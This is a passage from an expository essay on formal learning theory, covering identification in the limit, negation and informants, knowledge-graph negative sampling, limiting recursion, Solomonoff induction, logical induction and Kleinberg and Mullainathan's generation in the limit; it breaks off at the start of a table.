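Some recent work keeps the single guess but adds information to the examples. In *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, each string comes with a colour for each of its initial segments, and the colours depend on the actual language. For an alphabet of k letters, k + 1 colours are enough to make every family that we can list identifiable. A simpler scheme, which works only for some families, uses two colours to mark whether each initial segment is itself in the language. It works for the family of worlds in which all but finitely many strings are true, which cannot be identified without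 colours by any fixed number of guesses. If a string w is false in such a world, some longer string that begins with w is true, and when it appears, its colours show that w is false.

The colours in this scheme are indirect labels, and whoever adds them must already know which strings are true. The paper's motivation is that code with comments and proofs with intermediate steps are easier to learn from than code and proofs without them. Comments may well help in a similar way, but unlike the paper's colours, they aren't guaranteed to separate a world from every broader one.

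Angluin's condition is not enough for learners with practical restrictions. Every finite family meets it, yet *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives three worlds that a learner cannot identify if it remembers only its last guess. Let C be the multiples of 3, and let the worlds be C with 1 added, C with 2 added, and C with both. The learner has to track whether it has seen 1, 2, both or neither, but it has only three guesses in which to store these four situations, so two of them must share a guess. For example, if "only 1" and "neither" share a guess, the learner will respond the same way when 2 and the members of C follow, although the right answers differ.

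Privacy is a more severe restriction. A learner is differentially private if changing any one example barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, prove that when an adversary chooses the text, no such learner can identify a family in which one infinite world lies strictly inside another. This rules out even the bus example, since L4 lies inside L2. If the examples are instead drawn at random from the actual world, private identification is possible exactly when Angluin's condition holds.

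*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) also relaxes the goal, and drops the assumption that the actual world is on the list. Examples come at random from an arbitrary source, and the learner looks for the world on the list most likely to contain the next example, with no penalty for a guess that is too broad. If some world on the list achieves the lowest possible error, the gap between the learner's expected error and that minimum shrinks almost exponentially with the number of examples, whether or not the family has tell-tales. But if the list includes a world in which every statement is true, the learner can achieve zero error by always guessing it.

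Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju therefore add a stricter goal, that the guess must not strictly contain an equally good world. A learner can meet this goal, again almost exponentially fast, if the source can produce every statement in a tell-tale for one of the best worlds. They also construct a family in which every world has a tell-tale, but any deterministic learner that succeeds on all such sources fails on some source that does not meet this condition. On that source, its error probability is close to one half at infinitely many sample sizes.

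## When true statements also show what is false: negation and unique answers

Angluin's condition applies to any sets of strings, and one set of strings can easily lie strictly inside another. When the strings are true statements, negation can prevent this. Exactly one of "raven 7 is black" and "raven 7 is not black" is true, and a text that lists every truth has to include it. If raven 7 is white, the learner will eventually read that it is not black, and this true statement is evidence that "raven 7 is black" is false.

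### No world inside another

Suppose statements come in pairs, each the negation of the other, and every world in the family makes exactly one member of each pair true. Then no world L can lie strictly inside another world L′. If it did, some statement s would be true in L′ and false in L. The negation of s would be true in L and therefore also in L′, so both s and its negation would be true in L′, which contradicts the assumption.

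A learner can now use Gold's identification by enumeration with a text, guessing the first world on its list that contains everything it has read. No world listed before K contains all of K, so each of them lacks some truth of K and is ruled out when that truth appears in the text. Nothing in the text rules out K, so the learner eventually settles on it. As with an informant, the learner only needs to be able to list the worlds and check whether a given statement is true in each.

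The learner no longer needs an informant because it can make the labels itself. Whenever a statement appears, it labels that statement true and its negation false, and sooner or later it has labelled everything. (The argument concerns what is true, not what someone can prove. An incomplete theory proves neither member of some pairs, so its theorems can lie strictly inside those of another theory.)

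Labels also let a learner follow stricter rules about changing its guess. Aschenbach, Kötzing and Seidel (2018), in *Learning from Informants*, proved that if a computable learner can identify a family from an informant, then another can do so while changing its guess only when the data contradict it and never returning to a world it has given up. Angluin had shown that when learners have only a text, some identifiable families can't be identified without changing guesses that the data don't contradict.

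If the actual world is missing from the list, a learner given an ordinary text may settle permanently on a guess that is too broad. A text with negations eventually contradicts each world on the list, so the learner never settles on a wrong one. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) call such learners *reliable* in their survey *Learning Recursive Functions*. A reliable learner reveals its failure by changing its guess infinitely often, though nobody can recognise that at any particular moment.

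In the one-falsehood family with negations added, W0 contains s1, s2, s3 and so on, while W7 contains "not s7" in place of s7. The learner guesses W0 until a negation appears, then switches to the world in which that negation is true, so it changes its guess at most once. The earlier adversary withheld s50 until the learner guessed W50. It can still withhold s50 for an arbitrarily long time, but the learner can ignore its absence, because if s50 were false, "not s50" would eventually appear.

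The same approach works if any finite number of statements may be false. The learner guesses that the false statements are exactly those whose negations it has read. Aschenbach and colleagues use an equivalent example about sets of numbers to introduce informants.

A learner can still fail when the evidence is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle in which either all emeralds are green, or those examined before some time t are green and all later ones are blue. A learner that guesses "all green" until it sees a blue emerald succeeds in every case. A learner that always expects the colour to change at the next emerald fails if all emeralds are green, because it never guesses "all green". In the one-falsehood family, the corresponding mistake is to keep guessing that the first statement not yet seen is false.

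Negations do not always make the learner certain, either. In W0 the learner is right from the start but never finds out. This follows from a theorem by Lindner, reported by Zeugmann and Zilles, that no learner can announce its success on every member of a family if some member agrees with others on any finite amount of data, as W0 does with the Wn. If we remove W0, the learner can announce the answer as soon as it reads a negation. Gierasimczuk's *Identification through Inductive Verification* proves a general result of this kind for hypotheses about how many objects have a property. If a program can list the hypotheses, no two of them can be true together, and finitely many observations are enough to verify whichever is true, then a learner can identify the true one with certainty.

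### One right answer per question

A text can also show what is false without using negations. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" rules out Sydney, Melbourne and every other city if the question has only one right answer. Suppose that in each world, every question on an endless list has exactly one answer. A world is then a total function f, and the text lists its *graph*, the pairs (x, f(x)). Once (x, y) has appeared, every pair (x, y′) with a different answer is false. No graph can therefore lie strictly inside another, and guessing the first function that fits works as before. Statements with negations are the special case in which every question has the form "is s true?" and the answer is yes or no.

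Aschenbach and colleagues prove that a computable learner can identify a class of computable functions from their graphs exactly when one can identify the corresponding sets of pairs from an informant. To label a pair (x, y), the learner waits until the text gives the answer to x and compares it with y. This works only if every question has an answer. Otherwise the learner may wait forever, because it cannot tell whether a question has no answer or the answer has yet to appear.

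Research on learning functions is as old as Gold's work on languages. Zeugmann and Zilles compare the learner to a physicist who measures f(x) for one x after another and looks for the law. Enumeration identifies any class whose members a program can list, as long as every program on the list always halts, as with the primitive recursive functions. Jānis Bārzdiņš showed that these classes and their subclasses are exactly those in which a program can predict each next answer with only finitely many mistakes, if it must make some prediction whatever it has read.

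Enumeration may make about n mistakes before it reaches the nth function on the list. Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a method that makes far fewer mistakes on yes-or-no questions. With N candidates, the learner predicts the answer that most of the remaining candidates give. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For an infinite list, the learner works through blocks of candidates that grow very quickly, and makes at most about 4 log₂ n mistakes if the nth candidate is correct. If the millionth candidate is correct, that is about 80 mistakes instead of nearly a million. The bound does not limit the time between mistakes, so the last one may come very late.

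No computable learner can identify the class of all computable functions. Enumeration fails because no program can list only programs that always halt and include one for every computable function. If f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on were the functions computed by such a list, the function g(x) = f_x(x) + 1 would be computable but would differ from all of them. The lack of such a list does not by itself rule out other methods. For example, no program can list all the functions f whose first value, f(0), is the number of a program that computes f, but a learner can identify any of them by reading f(0).

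The general proof also uses an adversary. Suppose that a computable learner identifies every computable function whose answers are all 0 or 1. After presenting some answers, the adversary considers two continuations, one in which all further answers are 0 and one in which they are all 1. Both give computable functions, and the learner's current guess is wrong for at least one of them, so the learner must eventually change its guess on that continuation. The adversary simulates the learner on longer and longer parts of both continuations until it finds a change, presents the answers that led to it, and repeats. The resulting function is computable, since a program can carry out all these steps, but the learner changes its guess about it infinitely often.

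Because the answers in this proof are only 0 and 1, the result also applies to statements with negations. Even with negations, no computable learner can identify the family of all worlds whose truths some program can decide. Gold's classification gives the same limit for informants.

Allowing errors helps only partly. John Case and Carl Smith proved that learners can identify more classes if their final answer may be wrong about one question, and still more with each further error allowed. But even a learner allowed any finite number of errors cannot identify the class of all computable functions. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum showed that identifying this class is, in a precise sense, a less unsolvable problem than the halting problem.

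### Facts about objects

So far, a statement has been a single unit that is either true or false. Logicians also look inside statements, at objects, their properties and the relations between them. In 1981 Ehud Shapiro described *model inference*, in which the learner receives simple facts about an unknown structure, each marked true or false, and looks for axioms that imply all the true ones and none of the false ones. If the axioms imply a false fact, Shapiro's program checks the steps of the derivation to find a false axiom, which it discards. If the axioms don't imply a true fact, the program adds more specific versions of axioms it had discarded. Only a fact marked false would make the program discard an axiom such as "all ravens are black".

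Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein brought first-order structures, which consist of objects with properties and relations, into Gold's framework in 1986. Later work compares learners that read only positive facts about such structures with learners that also read negated ones. *Limit Learning Equivalence Structures* (Fokina, Kötzing and San Mauro, 2019) studies objects that fall into groups. Suppose infinitely many players form either one team or two infinite teams. The learner reads facts such as "Ana and Ben are teammates" but is never told that two players are on different teams.

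An adversary can describe two growing teams until the learner guesses that there are two. It then reveals that a player on one is a teammate of a player on the other, so they are a single team. Next it introduces new players as an apparent second team and waits for the learner to guess two again, repeating the process each time. If the learner at some point never guesses two again, the adversary keeps the teams separate, and the learner is wrong. Otherwise all the players end up on one team, and the learner has wrongly guessed two infinitely often. If the learner also receives negative facts, it can succeed by guessing one team until it reads that two players are not teammates, and two from then on.

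*Learning Families of Algebraic Structures from Text* (Bazhenov, Fokina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a family of structures can be learned from positive facts alone exactly when, for each structure, there is a sentence that is true in it and in no other structure in the family. The sentence may say that there are objects for which certain positive facts hold and certain others never do, and it may join infinitely many such claims with "or".

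For example, suppose there is one infinite team and one team of exactly n players, and the learner has to find n. The sentence for n = 3 is "there are three players who are all teammates and have no other teammates". The learner can look for such a group and keep it as its guess until another member turns up. The text eventually reveals another teammate for any three players from the infinite team, but never for the real team of three. The learner therefore uses the absence of further members as evidence, even though no finite amount of reading proves that the team is complete.

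A learner may also want to know only whether one particular sentence is true. Jain, Martin and Stephan (2006), in *Absolute versus probabilistic classification in a logical setting*, study this question for worlds in which each whole number either has or lacks a property P. They allow every combination, so the worlds cannot be enumerated. A learner that reads only facts of the form P(n) has the equivalent of a text, and one that also reads "not P(n)" whenever that is true has the equivalent of an informant.

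They prove that if the possible data include the negation of each possible fact, then for any sentence in their language of arithmetic there is a computable learner that settles on the right answer with probability 1 over the choice of world. The learner replaces "for all numbers" and "for some number" with claims about finite ranges of numbers, which it can check. As more data arrive, it uses longer ranges, chosen so that the probability that the finite version differs in truth value from the original sentence shrinks quickly towards zero.

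In the remaining worlds, which together have probability zero, a learner may never settle on an answer. An example is the sentence "there is a largest full number, and it is even", where a number x is "full" if every number strictly between x/2 and x has property P. If coin tosses decide which numbers have the property, a large number is very unlikely to be full, and with probability 1 there are only finitely many full numbers. The learner can check whether the largest one found so far is even, and from some point on it will be right. But in a world with infinitely many full numbers, it may keep changing its answer forever. Jain and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this without giving wrong answers in a set of worlds with positive probability.

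### When silence means no

The theorem about negations requires true negations to appear in the text, because the structure of truth helps a learner only if someone writes down the truths that exclude its wrong guesses. Suppose writers record only which ravens are black. In W7 the learner then reads every statement except s7 and never reads "not s7", so it faces the same difficulties as in the original one-falsehood family.

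People seldom write that something is false unless a reader might believe it, as in "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". Positive statements that rule out others are more common. For example, "Raven 7 is white" implies that raven 7 is not black. But many questions have several right answers. South Africa has three capitals, and Marie Curie had two daughters, so a page that names Irène as her daughter does not rule out Ève. A learner that expects one answer to every question will reject truths. It has to know which questions have a single answer, and this knowledge must come from its assumptions about the family of worlds. Occasionally a text provides a complete list of answers. For example, "Marie Curie had exactly two children", together with both names, rules out anyone else as her child.

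When a text neither states nor excludes something, the learner needs a rule for how to treat it. Under the *closed-world assumption*, which Raymond Reiter formulated for databases in 1978, any statement that does not follow from the recorded facts counts as false. This is sensible for an airline timetable, because if it shows no flight at noon, there is none. Under the *open-world assumption*, such a statement counts as unknown. This is safer for a medical file that does not mention an allergy, since perhaps nobody asked.

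The closed-world assumption does badly on the one-falsehood family. After a million statements from the list, it implies that infinitely many others are false, when at most one can be. It works much better when the known structure of the problem determines what else must be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Oliver Schulte's method for finding conservation laws in particle physics. The method chooses laws that allow every observed reaction and rule out as many unobserved ones as possible. The observed reactions imply that certain others are possible, and the method treats only the rest as forbidden. On the available data, its predictions exactly match those of the conservation laws in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles.

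A statement's absence is also informative if the learner knows how often the statement would appear if it were true. Jain and colleagues give an example in which true statement number n appears at each step with probability 2^−(n+1), and a blank appears in place of any false statement. If statement 3 is true, it has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing at each step, so the chance that it is still missing after 100 steps is (15/16)^100, about 0.16%. Under these conditions, a learner with only a text can identify, with probability 1, any family that is identifiable from an informant. But writers do not choose statements with known probabilities. A statement may be missing because it is false, too obvious to mention, or about something nobody has looked into.

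Programs that learn from *knowledge graphs* face this problem in practice. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts, such as (Marie Curie, child, Irène Joliot-Curie), and it usually contains no statements marked false. A program that learns to predict missing facts could do perfectly on such data by accepting everything, so its designers have to make negative examples. A common method, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues used in their 2013 system TransE, is to replace the person or thing at one end of a recorded fact with another from the graph. Training then adjusts the program to score the recorded fact above the altered one.

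Some of the altered facts are true. If the graph omits Marie Curie's younger daughter, the program may produce (Marie Curie, child, Ève Curie) and learn to score it as false. Random replacements rarely cause this error, but most are too absurd to teach much. Learning that Canberra was not Marie Curie's child does not help a program distinguish her children from other people. More plausible replacements teach finer distinctions, but they are more likely to be true. Suppose a woman speaks three languages and the graph lists only one. If the program replaces that language with one chosen at random from 1,000 others, including the two missing ones, the altered fact is true 2 times in 1,000. If it chooses at random from nine languages common in her country, again including those two, the altered fact is true 2 times in 9.

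Another approach is the *local closed-world assumption*. If the graph gives at least one answer to a question, the program treats all other answers as false, and if it gives none, the program draws no conclusion. This is reliable for places of birth, where there is only one right answer. For children or languages, the graph may list only some of the right answers, and the program then wrongly treats the rest as false.

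The same gaps affect the usual tests of these programs. Researchers hide some recorded facts and check whether the program ranks them above altered versions. They usually remove any altered version that the graph records as true, but they can't remove true ones that the graph lacks. If the fact about Ève is missing from the graph, a program that ranks it above the hidden fact about Irène gets a lower score.

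## Which truths a computer can reach in the limit

A learner can fail because it lacks evidence or because it cannot do the necessary computation. In the one-falsehood family the computation is trivial, but a text does not contain enough information to tell W0 from the other worlds. In arithmetic the obstacle is computation. No observation bears on whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A reasoner that could check all the even numbers would know, but no computer ever finishes checking them.

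Sergia, in *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and the discussion site LessWrong, describes a learner for which both limits matter. A machine starts from the axioms of a simple formal system and prints true statements one by one, deriving each from earlier ones. The learner reads the printout and predicts what comes next, much as a language model does. Sergia suspects that it will memorise what it has read without generalising to new statements, and calls "learning truth by observing finite samples of it" a "doomed task". The post contains four questions:

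1. Can a machine print all true statements in this way?
2. Can a program compute the probability that a true statement begins with a given symbol, at least for simple theories?
3. Can a program at least approximate this probability to any desired precision?
4. If we count how often the symbol comes first among the first n statements printed, does the frequency approach a limit as n grows? Does it matter whether the theory is *decidable*, meaning that some program can tell for any statement whether it follows from the axioms?

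### Answers that a machine may take back

A program normally decides a question by giving an answer and stopping. Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* examined what happens if it may change its answer. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, called a problem "solved in the limit" if an algorithm produces an endless series of guesses that, from some point on, are all correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, described a machine that prints "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times, as long as the last one is right. As with identification in the limit, nobody needs to know which answer is the last, and someone who always trusts the latest one makes only finitely many mistakes.

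A machine can settle in the limit whether a statement is a theorem of a given theory, provided a program can check the theory's proofs. The machine goes through all possible proofs in order of length. It answers "not a theorem" until it finds a proof of the statement, and "theorem" from then on, so it changes its answer at most once. This works even for undecidable theories.

Other questions need more changes of answer, such as whether an even number of the programs on a given list eventually halt. The machine can base its answer on how many have halted so far, but it may have to change it once for every program on the list. Putnam proved that a machine can settle a question in the limit exactly when the answers "yes" and "no" can each be written in the form "there is a number a such that, for every number b, R holds", where R is something a program can check.

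No machine can settle on the right answer for every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose a machine M did. We can code the steps of M as numbers, so facts about what M does are facts of arithmetic. Gödel's method of self-reference then gives an arithmetical sentence S that is true exactly when M does not settle on "true" for S. If M settles on "true", S is false, and if M settles on "false", S is true. The result also follows from Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences.

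The result concerns a single method for all sentences. For any one sentence, either a method that always answers "true" or one that always answers "false" is right from the start, though we may not know which. A single method works for every universal claim whose cases a program can check, such as the claim about sums of two primes. It answers "true" until it finds a counterexample, then switches to "false". But no method can settle, even in the limit, whether each program prints infinitely many numbers.

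We could also take limits of limits, using the answers one machine settles on as the successive guesses of another. In *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) showed that repeating this step finitely many times can produce any function definable in arithmetic. But harder sentences need more repetitions, and no fixed number is enough for all arithmetical truths.

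### The same pattern in evidence

Philosophers including Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte have developed a parallel theory for hypotheses about the world. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl, 1996) classifies hypotheses by what an inquirer can achieve by continuing to observe. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if observations eventually establish it whenever it is true, and *refutable* if observations eventually contradict it whenever it is false. For an ornithologist who inspects every bird, "some raven is not black" is verifiable and "all ravens are black" is refutable.

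A hypothesis is *decidable in the limit* if some method settles on the right verdict whatever we observe. Suppose we search the whole universe for other intelligent life, and the hypothesis is that between one and three other forms exist. We can answer "false" until we find one, then "true", and "false" again if we find a fourth. This method always ends up with the right verdict, although the hypothesis is neither verifiable nor refutable.

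The hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle is not even decidable in the limit. An adversary like Gold's could reveal new kinds until the inquirer concluded that there were infinitely many, then reveal none until the inquirer concluded that there were finitely many, and repeat this forever.

Schulte and Juhl report a theorem of Kelly's that a hypothesis is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its negation are equivalent to a list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". This is Putnam's condition, since "there is an a such that, for every b, R holds" joins one refutable claim for each a. For an ornithologist with only a text, "all ravens are black" amounts to "every raven eventually appears in the text". This hypothesis is not refutable, and the case of W0 showed that it is not decidable in the limit either.

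Limits on computation can make a problem harder than the evidence alone would. A computer may be unable to recognise that the data contradict a hypothesis, so the natural rule of rejecting a hypothesis as soon as this happens can stop it from finding the truth. According to Schulte and Juhl, there is a hypothesis that no computable method following this rule can even decide in the limit, although another program eventually rejects it exactly when it is false. That program sometimes keeps the hypothesis for a while after the data have ruled it out.

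### Listing truths and counting symbols

The answer to Sergia's first question depends on what "true" means. A machine can print every statement that follows from the axioms by going through all proofs, but no machine can print every statement that is true of the whole numbers. Such a printout would eventually contain either each arithmetical sentence or its negation, so a program could decide any sentence by waiting for one of the two to appear. But we have just seen that no machine can settle all these sentences, even in the limit. A learner that somehow received the printout could decide them by waiting too, but no computer could supply it.

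The other three questions concern frequencies, which depend on the order in which the machine prints the theorems. Suppose infinitely many theorems begin with "for all" (call these A) and infinitely many do not (call these B). If the machine alternates between them, the frequency of A approaches one half. If it prints two Bs after every A, the frequency approaches one third. If it prints 1 A, 9 Bs, 90 As, 900 Bs and so on, the frequency never approaches a limit. It is 10% after 10 statements, 91% after 100, about 9% after 1,000 and about 91% after 10,000. All three lists contain the same theorems, each exactly once. So the answer to the fourth question is that a limit may or may not exist, whether or not the theory is decidable.

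For the second and third questions, we need a probability that does not depend on the order of printing. We could number all the formulas, true or not, and pick formula n with probability 9/10ⁿ. The probability of picking a theorem that begins with "for all" is then a decimal with a 9 in place n if formula n is such a theorem and a 0 otherwise. A program that could compute this number to any precision would therefore decide which formulas beginning with "for all" are theorems. Such a program exists exactly when the theory is decidable, because every formula has an equivalent that begins with "for all".

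Even for an undecidable theory, a machine can approach the number from below by adding 9/10ⁿ whenever it finds a proof of a suitable formula n, but it can't compute how close its total is to the number.

### Predicting the printout

The list with blocks of 1, 9, 90 and 900 follows a simple rule, and a learner that found the rule could predict which kind of theorem comes next. This counts against Sergia's expectation that a frequency without a limit would prevent the learner from generalising. The post takes Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced around 1960, as the best possible learner. This method considers every program that might be producing the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts the next bit by averaging over the programs that fit so far.

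Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the main guarantee. If a k-bit program produces the whole sequence, the probabilities that the method gives to the wrong next bit add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant over the entire infinite sequence. This is because the method gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least c/2ᵏ, for some fixed number c. Apart from a technical adjustment that only helps, this probability is the product of the probabilities p it gave the correct bits. The sum of ln(1/p) over all bits is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant, and 1 − p is never larger than ln(1/p).

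Sergia's machine is a program, so the bound applies to its printout. If the program has 1,000 bits, the errors total at most about 693, apart from the constant, so the method can give the wrong bit at least as high a probability as the right one at most about 1,386 times. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it a strong result that the method can predict any such sequence after a relatively short initial part. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* extends the comparison to random sequences. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes only finitely many errors, so does Solomonoff's method.

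Solomonoff induction is not computable. Any computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, because a program can simulate the predictor and always print the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. A computable learner can still succeed on theorem lists if the machine prints something after every step of its work, repeating an old theorem when it has no new one. The list then has a primitive recursive program, and the learner can find one by trying such programs in turn, as in Gold's result on informative order.

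The bound holds equally for a machine that prints falsehoods, so predicting a printout is not the same as knowing the truth. It also assumes that a program chose the order. A better test of Sergia's worry is a list whose order no program could predict, such as correct additions like 12 + 31 = 43, with the numbers to be added chosen arbitrarily. The digits before each equals sign are unpredictable, but a rule fixes those after it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squares of the errors on the bits fixed by such a rule have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero. A learner that reads only correct additions therefore does generalise, giving the right answers to new ones a probability that approaches 1.

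Their bound is exponential in the length of the program that checks the rule, and for some rules the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. The bound is much smaller, polynomial in the program's length, when the bits to predict are yes-or-no labels that a program can compute within a known time. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones, where a simple rule labels complex films.

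The result for rules requires a program that can check whether the beginning of a list obeys the rule. No program can do this for the theorems of an undecidable theory. In a notation with full brackets, the beginning "(P and" can continue to a theorem only if P is a theorem, so checking it would require deciding whether P is a theorem. One commenter on LessWrong contrasted this problem with producing theorems, which is easier because a randomised program can produce any theorem by first finding a proof and then writing out its conclusion.

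Other commenters doubted the question mattered for language models. One argued that people mostly care about historical or practical facts, which we come to know differently from theorems, and that human mathematicians also use rules of thumb to spot likely truths. Another saw nothing in the set-up that connected it to truth rather than a stand-in for truth. This objection is fair, since the machine prints consequences of its axioms whether or not the axioms are true. A third agreed that learning only from positive examples is probably inefficient, but pointed out that models can learn from their mistakes in later training. Sergia complained that people were explaining why the problem would have little impact instead of answering it, and thought an expert could answer it in 15 minutes.

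### Sentences that never appear

How much a learner can find out from a list of theorems depends on the theory. Presburger arithmetic describes the whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Its axioms prove or refute every sentence in its language, so the list eventually contains each sentence or its negation. A learner can therefore use the list like any other text for a family closed under negation.

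Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for addition and multiplication, is incomplete if it is consistent. Some sentences are *independent*, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. One example is the arithmetical sentence that expresses "no proof from these axioms ends in a contradiction", so neither it nor its negation ever appears in the printout. Sergia wonders whether a theory without an induction axiom would be simpler, but Robinson arithmetic, which has addition and multiplication but no induction, is also incomplete and undecidable.

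In the one-falsehood family, a statement that never appears is false. But when the learner sees only theorems, an independent sentence and its negation are both missing, although one of them is true of the whole numbers. The axioms also describe other structures, and the independent sentence is true in some and false in others. The learner therefore can't find out from more theorems whether it is true of the whole numbers.

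A machine can still get some independent sentences right if it doesn't rely only on theorems. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a universal claim about proofs, and a program can check each proof. The method that accepts such claims until it finds a counterexample will therefore settle on the truth about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that reads a stream of theorems and assigns a probability to every sentence of the theory's language. By day n, for example, it might have read all the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe the algorithm's uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of all their consequences.

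Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The prices must satisfy the *logical induction criterion*, under which no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The criterion rules out a price for "1 + 1 = 2" that stays at 50 cents forever, because a trader could buy one share every day and, once the theorem had appeared, gain 50 cents on each. They prove that a computable algorithm can satisfy the criterion for any stream of theorems that a program produces.

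The probability of each sentence then approaches a limit, and the limits are *coherent*. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences that the axioms refute. If sentence A implies sentence B, B's limit is at least as high as A's. If A and B exclude each other, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of their limits.

A program that waited for proofs could also give theorems a probability of 1 in the end. Logical induction can give them a probability close to 1 well before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. They can prove it for each input n, but the proof requires running the program. For large enough n, logical induction gives the statement about input n a probability close to 1 by day n, however much later its proof appears. The same holds for any series of theorems that a program can write down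 quickly, even if they are hard to prove. Here too, a learner that receives only theorems generalises to theorems it has not yet seen.

Independent sentences have limiting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of a share in such a sentence went to 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares when the price fell below 50 cents, another 25 cents when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1. No theorem would ever rule out a payout, so the trader's possible profit would grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. The same argument applied to the negation shows that the limit cannot be 1.

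The algorithm therefore never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the algorithm gives on day n to "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. But its probability that there is no contradiction of any length stays below 1 even in the limit. The simple method of accepting universal claims until they fail does better on this sentence, but it doesn't cover more complicated ones. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable procedure can have coherent limits and also become certain of every true universal claim.

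*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) reports that no single computable probability function on the sentences of arithmetic can track either truth or provability in Peano arithmetic. Logical induction avoids this restriction because its probabilities are computable on each day but need to be coherent only in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They show that a series of probabilities that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if every probability on day 23 were set to 0.

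## Producing new true statements without identifying the truth

A learner that cannot find out which world it is in may still be able to say true things about it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for every *countable* family, meaning one whose worlds we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as each world has infinitely many truths. A single algorithm achieves generation in the limit for all such families, meaning that from some point on it produces only new truths. It only needs to check whether a given statement is true in a given world on the list.

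Sometimes the examples seen so far guarantee that other statements are true. Suppose a bus runs at regular intervals, and either it started on some particular day or it has always been running. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that no learner can identify this family. But given that the bus ran on days 5 and 8, a generator can safely add days 11, 14 and 17. The bus may run every day rather than every three days, but it runs on those days in either case. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define the *closure* of the examples as the set of statements that are true in every world consistent with them.

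On the one-falsehood family, the closure contains nothing new, because any statement sn that has not appeared is false in Wn, and Wn still fits the evidence. The generator must therefore keep producing statements that the evidence does not guarantee, yet eventually always be right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show how this can happen by adding any finite number of extra days to a bus timetable that has a starting day. No unseen day is certain, but a generator can take the two latest days it has read, say 40 and 43, and add the interval between them to get 46. Its answer is always right once all the extra days have appeared and later regular days have followed, because the two latest days are then regular ones.

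### Why the first world that fits is not enough

One strategy is to take the first world on the list that fits the text and produce the first of its truths that has not yet appeared in the text. Like identification by enumeration, this strategy fails on a text if a world broader than K comes before K on the list.

In the one-falsehood family with W0 first on the list, the generator stays with W0 forever and always produces the first statement missing from the text so far. If the actual world is W7, the text eventually includes s1 to s6 but never s7, the only false statement. Once s1 to s6 have appeared, the generator produces s7 at every step.

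### Critical worlds

If two worlds fit and one lies inside the other, generating from the narrower one is safer, since all its truths are also true in the broader one. An infinite list may contain narrower and narrower worlds that all fit, so there may be no narrowest one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore compare each world only with those before it on the list. A world Ln is *critical* at step t if it fits everything read so far and Ln ⊆ Li for every earlier world Li that also fits. The first world that fits is always critical, because no earlier world fits.

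At step t, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the critical worlds among the first t worlds on the list.
2. It chooses the last of them.
3. It produces the first statement that is true in that world and has not appeared in the text.

If none of the first t worlds fits, it produces anything.

To see why this works, suppose K is at position z. If a world before K lacks a truth of K, the text eventually presents that truth, and the world no longer fits. Only finitely many worlds come before K, so after some step the only ones that still fit contain all of K. From then on K is critical. Any critical world after K must lie inside K, because K is an earlier world that fits. So once t is also at least z, the algorithm chooses either K or a world inside K, and everything true in the chosen world is true in K.

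The proof does not require the algorithm to settle on K or on any world. The algorithm may keep moving to later, narrower worlds forever, so it may draw on less and less of the truth. The next section discusses breadth, which is how much of the truth a generator can cover.

A computer cannot check that one infinite world lies inside another by testing statements one at a time. The computable version of the algorithm therefore compares the worlds only on the first m statements, and raises m until the last world that passes this weaker test contains a new truth among those m. The search always ends because a world that fails the test never passes it again as m grows, so the choice changes at most t − 1 times, and the world that remains has infinitely many truths. The chosen world may not lie inside K, but once K itself always passes, every statement among the first m that is true in the chosen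 world is also true in K, so the output is true.

### The algorithm on the one-falsehood family

Let the list be W0, W1, W2 and so on. W0 always fits, so it is always critical. The only other critical world is the Wn whose missing statement sn is the first that has not appeared. To be critical, a later world Wk would have to lie inside Wn, but sn is true in Wk and false in Wn.

Suppose the actual world is W3 and the text presents the other statements in order.

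| Step | New in the text | Worlds examined | Last critical world | Output |
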